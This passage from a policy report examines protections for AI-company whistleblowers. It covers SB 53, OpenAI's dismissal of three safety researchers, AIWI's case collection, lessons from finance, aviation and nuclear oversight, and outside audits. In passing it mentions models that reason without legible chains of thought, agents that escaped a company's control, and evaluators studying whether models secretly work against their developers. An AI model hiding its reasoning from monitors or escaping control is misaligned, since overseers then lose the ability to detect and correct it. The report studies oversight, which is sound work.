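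Coxon's warning concerned the speed of AI development and did not identify an inadequate safeguard at Anthropic. It still drew lawmakers' attention and led the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, to endorse the idea of "pacing", or slowing the most advanced research so that safety work can catch up. According to KJZZ, Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access.

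It is hard to know how much of this to credit to Coxon. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter calling for a slowdown. METR's report had frightened many others too. His resignation probably sped up a change already under way.

The promised access followed. In October Anthropic announced that METR staff would receive "employee-like access" to its offices, internal tools and systems. It told its own employees to share information with METR, apart from certain categories such as the internal designs of its models. OpenAI said it had run a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. This access lets more people outside a company find out when a safeguard is weak, though it does not strengthen the safeguard itself.

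### The researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026

On 1 October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two days earlier, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had signed the White House accord, in which companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Karl Koch of AIWI and two co-authors (Koch 2026), draws attention to the timing. Its writers help whistleblowers for a living, so they are not neutral, and the timing alone does not show why OpenAI dismissed the researchers.

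Balesni and Korbak had spent much of their careers on a safeguard called chain-of-thought monitoring. Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer, and developers can read it to look for signs that a model intends to deceive them. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, they led a paper that urged companies to preserve this ability. Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors.

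By the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, drafted a proposal asking companies not to adopt such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI channel that included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Balesni and colleagues then wrote a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. This account comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times also published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

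Korbak, by contrast, dealt with Greenblatt as part of METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had allowed the investigation and made Korbak its technical contact, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president responsible for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. He communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's own messaging system and the encrypted app Signal.

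On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) also questioned OpenAI about METR's access, asking why it had provided data for only a limited period and whether it had refused METR or Redwood anything they requested.

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. Balesni says the investigators suspected Greenblatt of being the leaker. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to The Information. A week after the phone checks, OpenAI dismissed the three in separate meetings at the same hour.

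They describe different explanations for their dismissals:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him that he had interacted with a third party "through unsanctioned channels", and that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He says he received no details and nothing in writing.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.
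- Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had once needed access for her work and says she asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, she says, reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

OpenAI disputes that it punished anyone for speaking about safety. In its public statement of 9 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it referred to "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described. The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It also said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

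The researchers deny ever sharing confidential information outside OpenAI. The company has not publicly identified the information, the recipient or the policy involved, so outsiders cannot check its account. It may have good reasons, since publishing the details could reveal the secret it wants to protect or expose it to a lawsuit. But the researchers say OpenAI gave them no written explanation, and if that is true, they could not answer the charge even in private. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi observed that the known facts are consistent with either a pretext for the firings or a serious breach that any company would have had to punish.

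### The researchers' letter and what followed

The three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with outside experts. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), they wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

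OpenAI said that it "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. This required little change from the company, which had already announced the plan for outside assessors and went on to carry out the pilot with METR and Redwood. But it had also released Astra in September, while acknowledging that the model was harder to monitor than earlier ones. Days before the release, Pachocki had said he wanted to prevent a race towards models nobody can monitor. OpenAI's agreement that the whole industry should preserve monitoring did not commit it to giving up a more powerful design if competitors did not.

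Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and there are no independent figures on how common this fear is. It would be reasonable, though, for any employee who does not know which contacts the company permits. OpenAI will not explain what the three did wrong, so its remaining staff cannot be sure how to avoid doing the same.

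The dismissals have prompted a limited congressional inquiry. On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who had raised safety concerns or spoken to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss staff for sharing safety information, and to keep a pause on work with the company's most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

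The lawmakers gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer. A letter from individual members has no legal force, and Democrats were in the minority when they sent it. Democrats will control the House from January, and a committee could then subpoena the answers.

No lawsuit by any of the three appears to have become public by mid-November. Attorney General Bonta's suit against OpenAI does not include a retaliation claim.

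### Whether SB 53 protects contact with an outside evaluator

Neither section 1107.1 nor section 1102.5 lists outside evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures, so talking to METR is not protected, whichever account of the dismissals is true.

If the researchers' account is accurate, Korbak spoke to METR because that was his job, Balesni had permission to contact Greenblatt, and neither revealed a secret. Even if they did nothing wrong, they would need to have made a protected disclosure to sue for retaliation under SB 53, and their conversations with METR and Greenblatt would not count.

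If OpenAI's account is accurate and one of the researchers gave an outsider confidential details of a model's design, SB 53 would not protect the disclosure, even if the design was dangerous. The federal exemption for trade secrets would not protect it either, unless the outsider was an official or a lawyer. Sending the same details to California's Attorney General could have been protected if the researcher had reasonable cause to believe the design created a catastrophic danger.

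Korbak's account could help OpenAI in court. The company could argue that it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, and that this was a legitimate reason unconnected to any protected report. SB 53 sets a high standard of proof for employers, but OpenAI would have little trouble meeting it if Korbak agreed that this was the reason.

The researchers would have a stronger claim based on what they said inside OpenAI. All three worked on safety, and Korbak and Balesni helped investigate agents that had escaped the company's control, so a court would probably accept at least those two as covered employees. Korbak complained internally that METR would have too little access. Balesni told a senior executive and a board member that he was worried about unreadable models. They were valid recipients if they had authority over him, or if they were covered employees who could correct the problem.

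The content of their complaints is harder to fit into the law. A proposal that the industry avoid an entire type of design may be too general to describe a "specific and substantial danger". Balesni's case would be stronger if he had warned that a particular OpenAI model was likely to hide dangerous behaviour from its monitors. Korbak objected to the scope of an investigation, so he would have to explain how restricting METR could leave a catastrophic risk undetected.

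Wang's position is probably the weakest on the public facts. She signed the July open letter, which asked the US government to slow AI development. The government is a permitted recipient, but the letter expressed a view about the whole industry and did not report a danger created by OpenAI. She may also have made internal complaints that would qualify.

Any of the three researchers would then have to show that a protected complaint contributed to the dismissal. The timing might help, since all three had recently been outspoken. OpenAI would point to the leak investigation, which began after a newspaper-style disclosure unrelated to their internal complaints. If the researchers showed the connection, OpenAI would finally have to identify the information they mishandled and prove to a high standard that it would have dismissed them even without the complaints.

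They might also bring a common-law claim that their dismissals violated public policy. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, and a lawyer could argue that California policy therefore favors employees speaking frankly to evaluators. OpenAI could answer that the Legislature considered protecting the staff of outside evaluators and chose not to.

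The gap will matter more as evaluators move into company offices. A METR assessor working in Anthropic's offices is still not an Anthropic employee. If the tester in the invented case told this assessor about the 12 harmful answers she found, she might be following her employer's instructions, but SB 53 would not protect her if the employer later decided she had said too much. She would be safer if she also sent her manager the warning in writing.

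### AIWI's case collection

The most systematic record of such cases is a collection that AIWI last updated in March 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. It covers 22 cases at AI and technology companies, chosen from more than 70 that AIWI had identified. Six involve named people:

- Daniel Kokotajlo and the right-to-warn letter, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind
- Frances Haugen, who exposed harmful content on Facebook
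- Timnit Gebru, who criticised the risks of language models at Google
- Jack Poulson, who objected to a Google surveillance product
- Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla
- Shane Jones, who warned about violent images from a Microsoft image generator

Four of the six whistleblowers first reported their concerns internally. AIWI finds that all six cases had an impact on the company, but it counts public or regulatory scrutiny as impact, a standard that almost any whistleblower who becomes famous would meet. Fewer cases led to changes in products. Google ended the product Poulson objected to, Tesla recalled two million vehicles, and Microsoft changed its image generator. AIWI credits two cases with a significant influence on legislation: Haugen's on European and British internet law, and Kokotajlo's on SB 53.

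The other 16 cases are anonymous disclosures from March 2025 to February 2026. Six involve OpenAI, five involve xAI, and the rest involve companies including Anthropic and Meta. Many concern safeguards. In one, OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its flagship models from months to days. In another, members of xAI's safety team had raised concerns about sexual material involving children and the company had not acted. AIWI also reports that OpenAI built a tool that used employees' internal messages and email to work out who had seen leaked information. AIWI's overall findings on the anonymous cases do not mention any company restoring a safeguard.

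The collection cannot show how often whistleblowing works. AIWI picked cases about AI safety or frontier companies from a larger group that had helped raise awareness among insiders. It relied on public information and asked the whistleblowers to review their case studies, but did not ask the companies for their side. Warnings would seldom become public if managers quietly ignored them or quietly fixed the problem. The many cases from OpenAI could reflect worse conduct, a larger staff, more press attention or employees who are more willing to talk.

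### Which disclosures changed a safeguard

The table compares the cases from AI companies, including those of Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer whose lawsuit is pending, and Jones, whose case AIWI describes. A blank result means no change appears to have become public.

| Case | Subject and route | Company's response | What happened to the employee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and the open letter, 2024 | Exit contracts; press and public letter | OpenAI apologised | Resigned, risking nearly $2 million | OpenAI dropped the exit terms; influence on SB 53 |
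| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Security; memo and board | No public answer in the first week | Dismissed | |
| Jones, Microsoft, 2024 | Harmful images; internal, then regulators and public | Changed the product | Still at Microsoft | Safer image generator, on AIWI's account |
| Kim, xAI, 2024–2025 | Biological-weapons safeguards; supervisor | Supervisor allegedly called AI safety "useless" | Dismissed | Lawsuit pending |
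| OpenAI safety executive, January 2026 | Product launch and child safety; internal | Denied a link to her dismissal | Dismissed | |
| Two OpenAI employees, 2026 | Monitoring of tests; executives, later the press | Tests had to stay on schedule | Anonymous | Better monitoring, after the attack |
| Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Pace of AI development; public resignation | Chief executive endorsed pacing | Resigned | Public debate; helped bring in outside evaluators |
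| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, OpenAI, October 2026 | Readable reasoning, outside access and pace; mainly internal | Agreed with their letter, denied retaliation | Dismissed | Questions from House Democrats |

Kokotajlo and Coxon had the clearest effects, but neither reported an inadequate safeguard. Employees who did warn a frontier developer about a safeguard have achieved little. The two OpenAI employees came closest to prompting a change, but the company improved its monitoring in response to the attack rather than their warnings.

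One reason may be that contract changes are easier to make and verify than better safeguards. OpenAI could delete a clause from its exit papers in a day without delaying a product, and journalists could check the new version. Better monitoring takes engineers and computing power and may postpone a release, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has done it properly.

Jones's case supports this explanation. A journalist or regulator who doubted him could type a request into the image generator and look at the result, and Microsoft had a visible, embarrassing problem to fix. Nobody outside OpenAI could have checked in the spring of 2026 how well the company was monitoring its test environments. A weak biological filter is between these two cases, since an outsider can try to get past it but may need an expert to judge the answer.

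The pattern rests on eight cases, and cases that never became public could change it. Suppose employees at a company raised 100 concerns about safeguards in a year, managers fixed 90 of them, and only employees whose concerns were not fixed went to the press. Outsiders would see up to ten failures and none of the 90 successes. The public cases show that serious warnings can fail and that the people who make them can lose their jobs, but not how often this happens.

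## How well employee reports work in finance, aviation and nuclear power

Finance has had thousands of cases, compared with a handful in AI, and researchers have counted who exposed the wrongdoing, what happened to them and whether money made a difference. There are fewer figures for aviation and nuclear power, but employees there, like AI testers, usually report a danger rather than a theft.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

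Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied who first exposes fraud at large American companies. They started from 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004, kept those against companies with at least $750 million in assets, and dropped those that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. That left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom. They read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who had first exposed the alleged fraud, and a year later they classified every case again without looking at their first answers.

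In about 30% of cases the company itself revealed the problem, typically after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152 cases, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors about 10% and the SEC 7%.

These figures probably understate what employees contribute. Dyck and colleagues credit whoever started the chain of events that exposed a fraud. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, although the press called Enron employee Sherron Watkins the whistleblower. They acknowledge that an insider may have secretly tipped off some of the people they credit. The sample also leaves out undiscovered frauds and those that companies stopped early.

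The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, has newer and broader figures. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, described by the members who investigated them between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips first revealed 43% of the frauds, and internal audit came second with 15%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they were the first to reveal roughly 24% of all the frauds (0.43 × 0.55), and some of the anonymous tips presumably came from employees too. External auditors found 2%, although 83% of the organisations had external audits of their accounts.

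ACFE members submitted cases they had worked on, so the sample was not random. Of the cases with a known region, 43% came from the United States and Canada, where tips revealed only 36% of frauds. ACFE cautions that its data do not cover all fraud and do not show which industries have the most of it.

The kind of fraud matters even more for a comparison with AI. In 90% of ACFE's cases, someone stole or misused their employer's resources, and the median loss was $104,000. The employer is the victim and normally wants to hear about it. In the cases Dyck and colleagues studied, the companies themselves were accused of misleading investors. An AI tester who thinks her managers have released an unsafe model is in a position like that of employees at those companies, so the lower share, 17%, is probably the better guide to how often people like her come forward successfully.

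### Cash rewards

Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower receives 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. The government pays a large share of American medical bills, so employees in health care can claim this reward far more often than employees elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues used this difference as a natural experiment and found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in all other industries.

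The effect remained after two other possible explanations were taken into account. Health care is heavily regulated, which might make its staff more alert to wrongdoing, and its companies might have fewer layers of management, which would let more people see what executives do. Rewards also did not seem to attract baseless claims, since the proportion of frivolous shareholder suits was lower in health care than elsewhere.

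The result rests on few cases. The published percentages imply that about 17 of the 152 cases came from health care and that employees exposed about seven of those, so three or four different cases would have changed the result considerably. The rewards are also slow and uneven. Three whistleblowers in the sample had received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, after lawsuits that took five to ten years.

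Dyck and colleagues argued that the government should offer rewards for exposing corporate fraud in general. Congress introduced such rewards for securities violations in 2010. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects, provided they exceed $1 million. It awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in fiscal year 2025, down from $255 million the year before, according to the employment law firm Outten & Golden (2026). These totals don't show how many of the recipients would have stayed silent without the programme.

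Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's federal bill offers whistleblowers a reward. Adding the SEC's reward rates of 10% to 30% to SB 53 would achieve little, because the law's largest penalty is $1 million per violation. An employee would receive $100,000 to $300,000 from a penalty of that size, while Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million when he refused OpenAI's exit terms. At the same rates, a €600 million fine under the EU's AI Act would bring an employee at least €60 million, but EU law doesn't provide for such payments.

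A reward of this kind also requires a violation, so there may be no penalty to share in variant A of the invented case, where the company publishes its 3% failure rate. Because the payment grows with the penalty, an employee has some reason to wait until a breach becomes serious. Such a delay is tolerable when the harm is financial, but much less so when it could be an epidemic.

### What happens to people who report fraud

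Of the employees whom Dyck and colleagues could name, 82% said that their employer had dismissed them, pushed them into resigning or significantly changed their duties. Many other employees concealed their identity, though the 2009 manuscript gives their share as 45% in one place and 37% in another. The 82% comes from a small sample and relies on the employees' own accounts. But these employees had decided to speak despite the risk, so the average employee might expect worse.

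Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the whistleblower protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made employees more likely to expose fraud. The Act uses the same employee-friendly burden of proof as SB 53, and lawyers and campaigners had expected whistleblowers to win often.

Retaliation complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act go first to the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). *Unfulfilled Expectations*, by the law professor Richard Moberly, covers every decision from the Act's first three years, more than 700 in all. It reports that OSHA found for the employee in 13 of 361 cases, or 3.6%, and that administrative judges did so in six of 93 appeals, or 6.5%.

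Most employees lost because their cases did not meet the Act's legal requirements, before anyone decided why their employer had punished them. OSHA rejected two thirds of cases on these grounds, and the judges rejected 95%. Some employees had missed the 90-day deadline, while others worked for a private subsidiary or had reported fraud in general rather than fraud against shareholders. When OSHA considered the reason for the punishment, employees won only 10.7% of the time, which Moberly attributes to officials misapplying the burden of proof. Judges who considered the reason found for the employee in 55.6% of cases.

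Congress amended the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2010, doubling the deadline for filing complaints to 180 days and covering subsidiaries. By then the Labor Department had upheld 25 complaints and rejected 1,066, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Federal bureaucracy dismisses most Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower claims*. The table gives OSHA's total results for fiscal years 2018 to 2023 under the laws for finance, aviation and nuclear power.

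| Law | Decisions | Found for the employee | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn or moved to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley (finance) | 803 | 9 | 156 | 466 | 172 |
| Aviation statute | 484 | 13 | 81 | 330 | 60 |
| Nuclear statute | 159 | 2 | 43 | 91 | 23 |

OSHA upheld two of 114 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints in 2023, the newest year on its statistics page as of May 2026, and another 17 ended in settlements. The 2010 amendments removed two of the obstacles Moberly identified, yet OSHA still upholds about 1% of complaints.

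A low success rate does not by itself show that the law fails honest whistleblowers. Employers' lawyers say that many complaints are weak, and a company with a bad case will often settle before OSHA decides. About a fifth of the Sarbanes-Oxley complaints in the table ended in a settlement or a win. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, found a similar share, 21%, in official 2007 data on all of OSHA's whistleblower laws. The figures don't show what the employees received, so a settlement could mean reinstatement or a modest cheque.

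Still, these results are a warning for AI staff, because Grassley's bill would send their complaints to the Labor Department under the aviation procedure. Under that procedure, OSHA upheld 13 of 484 complaints in six years. The department may also reorganise. A proposal for the 2027 fiscal year would have OSHA keep 76 whistleblower staff, about two thirds of the total, for complaints under general workplace-safety law, according to a summary on JD Supra.

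SB 53 lets employees sue directly instead of going through OSHA, and Moberly's figures suggest that judges are more generous than OSHA to employees on the question of motive. But most of the employees in his study never reached that question. SB 53 has more limits that can exclude a claim than Sarbanes-Oxley had, at least for an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law.

### What Boeing's engineers knew about the 737 MAX

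Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led the aircraft's new flight-control software, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it.

Some Boeing employees had seen the weakness years earlier. In a simulator session in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked colleagues whether the failure of one sensor could trigger the software. Boeing kept the single-sensor design and increased how far the software could move the aircraft's horizontal tail, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Key officials at the Federal Aviation Administration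 (FAA), which certifies aircraft, did not know about the increase.

The engineers raised these concerns with colleagues and managers at Boeing. The way the FAA certifies aircraft helps explain why the concerns went no further. The agency cannot check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees approve much of the design on its behalf. Since 2009 Boeing had selected and managed these employees, known as authorised representatives. They acted for the FAA but depended on Boeing for pay and promotion. A House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes found that a representative had questioned repeated activation of the software and the effect of bad sensor data, but only inside Boeing. Other representatives knew about the ten-second result and did not tell the FAA either.

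Delegation therefore weakened reporting in two ways. An engineer who took a problem to an authorised representative could reasonably think she had alerted the regulator, although the information had never left the company. The FAA also had fewer officials of its own who knew the design well enough to ask the right questions. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the representatives who answered reported perceiving undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

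Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the aircraft, warned about a different problem. In June 2018 he wrote to the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers were making mistakes, and urged him to stop production, but Boeing did not. After the first crash Pierson, by then retired, wrote to the chief executive and the board, and in December 2019 he testified to Congress. Investigators disagree about whether he had identified a cause of the accidents. The Ethiopian authorities blamed the sensor's failure on a manufacturing fault, while American and French investigators thought a bird had struck it.

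Getting information to the regulator did not guarantee action either. In December 2018, FAA specialists estimated that without a correction the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing revised the software, and the second crash happened three months later.

A law Congress passed in December 2020 forbade manufacturers to interfere with authorised representatives, the employees who approve designs for the government, and gave the FAA more say over who could serve. It also extended the aviation whistleblower statute, which had covered airlines and their contractors, to manufacturers' staff. In February 2024, twelve years after the simulator session, an expert panel created by that law found that Boeing's reformed system still left room for retaliation against these representatives, for example through decisions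 on pay.

### The nuclear allegation programme

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, treats employees' warnings as a routine source of information. Its allegation programme accepts claims of wrongdoing or inadequate safety from anyone, including contractors and neighbours of a plant. For each allegation, a panel of NRC staff decides whether to send inspectors, ask the plant's owner for an explanation or begin a formal investigation. The NRC then writes to the person who made the allegation, if it knows who they are, to explain what it found. In the 2010s it received several hundred allegations a year and substantiated a minority of them.

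That rate is less discouraging than it would be if the commission had to investigate each allegation from scratch. It already has resident inspectors, usually two, who work full-time at each operating plant and can go almost anywhere in it. If a technician reports that a crew skipped a valve test, an inspector can look at the valve and the maintenance log the next day. The inspector doesn't need to know who complained, and a false alarm takes a few hours to check.

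The plant's licence then sets the standard. It specifies which equipment must work and how often staff must test it, and the owner needs the commission's approval to change those terms. Inspectors can also grade many findings by how much the fault raises the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million falls in the lowest category, and an increase of more than one in ten thousand falls in the highest. Engineers may dispute the calculation, but they agree on the measure and the thresholds.

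The Millstone plant in Connecticut shows the strength and limits of this arrangement. In 1992 the engineer George Galatis noticed that during refuelling the plant moved all its hot fuel into a storage pool at once, although the safety analysis behind its licence assumed that it would normally move a third. After years of pressing his employer, Northeast Utilities, he petitioned the NRC in 1995, and *Time* magazine put his story on its cover in March 1996. The commission kept the site's reactors closed, in one case for more than three years, and imposed a fine of $2.1 million, then a record. But its own staff had known about the refuelling practice for years without objecting. Despite having inspectors on site and a clear licence to enforce, the commission did not act until Galatis insisted. The fraud cases studied by Dyck and colleagues also include Northeast Utilities, as a case in which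 an employee discovered misconduct while trying to maintain safety standards.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can punish a company for retaliating against an employee, in addition to any claim the employee brings through the Labor Department. SB 53 does not give AI testers a safety regulator with this power.

### What carries over to AI

Employees almost certainly have the same advantage in AI that they have in finance. Dyck and colleagues estimated that people without inside access were 15 percentage points less likely to expose a fraud, because insiders come across the evidence in their work while outsiders have to search for it. The tester in the invented case knew that 12 of 400 attempts had succeeded because she had run them.

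Methods of proving misconduct in these industries apply only partly to AI. A fraud claim depends on a false statement, which accounts, invoices and emails can reveal. Variant C, the false claim that no attempt got through, has the same structure. Variant B, the skipped round of tests, resembles the Millstone case, except that the NRC must approve changes to a nuclear plant's licence, while an AI developer can revise its own framework.

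Variant A has no close equivalent in these industries. The Boeing pilot's ten-second response was alarming because the safety analysis allowed only four seconds. Under FAA rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, so the engineer who asked about the sensor was also pointing to a possible breach, whether or not he described it as one. There is no comparable limit or rule for judging the tester's 3%.

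Regulators could set a fixed limit on safeguard failures, but borrowing the method from engineering would be difficult. A limit on valve failures rests on decades of records, and valves do not adapt as attackers do. A filter that stops 97% of attempts this month may stop far fewer after someone publishes a new trick, so enforcing a fixed limit would require repeated testing against current methods. The security of model weights is closer to ordinary engineering, because an inspector can check who has access and whether the locks work.

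Clear standards would not be enough. Boeing's engineers had them, but their warnings stayed inside the company because the people authorised to act for the regulator worked there. Even with a numerical limit, the tester would need someone outside the company who was able and willing to act on her report.

Reports about AI safeguards may also have less time to work. The typical fraud in ACFE's data lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, and a court can order a thief to repay the money. Galatis took about four years to get his reactors closed, and the fuel pool did not fail in that time. A company may replace an AI model within months, and a person who has copied dangerous instructions from it still has them after the company fixes the filter. A reporting system as slow as a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint could vindicate the tester long after her warning had stopped being useful.

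## Whether employee disclosures can replace outside review of safeguards

An outside reviewer who examined every model before release would not have to wait for an employee to come forward. No American law on frontier models requires such a review yet. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, California is setting standards for auditors, and several companies have promised to give outside reviewers access.

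### Audits in Illinois and California

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies most of SB 53's duties and definitions and adds an audit. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance. A company that qualifies later has 90 days to meet this requirement. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

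The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls in detail. Since the Act requires a company to follow its own framework and forbids materially false statements about risk, a competent auditor should discover the skipped tests in variant B of the invented case and the false claim in variant C. In variant A, where the company publishes its 3% failure rate, the auditor could confirm that the right people had reviewed the figure but could not call it too high, because the Act sets no limit for such a judgment.

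The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The state is also entitled only to a redacted copy. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel like California's, and lets covered employees use the state Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires audits, and that New York's frontier law has no whistleblower provisions.

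California has begun to regulate the auditors. Governor Newsom signed two laws in September 2026. The first requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). They may charge companies market rates for assessments but may not accept a fee that depends on the result. The second requires the state to open a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out audits of the controls that companies need to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A registered auditor may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or retaliate against its own employees for whistleblowing.

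The SB 813 framework is voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, so no developer has to hire any of these auditors. An early version of the bill gave companies a strong reason to take part, because if someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care. The final law makes an audit only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. Legislators also changed the definition of an audit from a check on whether a model met minimum safety requirements to a check on the company's internal controls.

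Besides the FRONTIER Act, at least one other proposal would have overridden the state laws on audits. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill that would have barred states from requiring independent evaluations. After public criticism, the company said it would let states set standards for evaluators.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

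Under the voluntary White House accord, each company's outside auditor or evaluator would check whether its controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended, and a board committee would receive the findings. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or testing method, and the companies will meet regularly to develop standards. So for now, each company can choose its auditor and decide what its controls are supposed to achieve.

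Companies have kept earlier promises of this kind unevenly. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the White House in 2023. The average was 54%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%. The scores are based on what companies disclosed, so some may have done more than they showed. But if a company doesn't disclose an audit, outsiders can't tell whether one took place.

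Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work temporarily inside a company, could see much more. Anthropic and OpenAI promised them employee-like access in September. Anthropic first chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would pay their own costs.

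The four organisations that OpenAI agreed to let in have separate tasks. Apollo Research will have a team of six there for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of the company's own tests. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

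*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall well short of what Altman pledged. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal chat, the company limits which staff they can talk to, and none of them will check whether it keeps its own safety commitments. The first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so they would probably not cover the filter in the invented case, which is meant to stop the public from getting help with a weapon.

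### Comparing a report with a review

The table compares an employee's report with Illinois's audit, which is the strictest review in American law, and with OpenAI's agreements, which are the most detailed of the voluntary schemes.

| | Employee's report | Illinois audit | OpenAI's embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whatever an employee notices and decides to report | Every large developer, once a year | Subjects agreed with OpenAI |
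| Timing | Any time, including before release | Often after release | During training and internal use |
| Evidence | Whatever she sees in her job | All materials reasonably necessary | Selected models, records and staff |
| Technical skill | Deep knowledge of her own area | Experience with experts in frontier safety | Specialists in each subject |
| Independence | Salary and equity come from the company | Company chooses and pays the auditor | Company agrees the scope and may ask for redactions |
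| Standard | The law, the framework or her own judgement | The Act and the company's framework | The evaluators' own methods |
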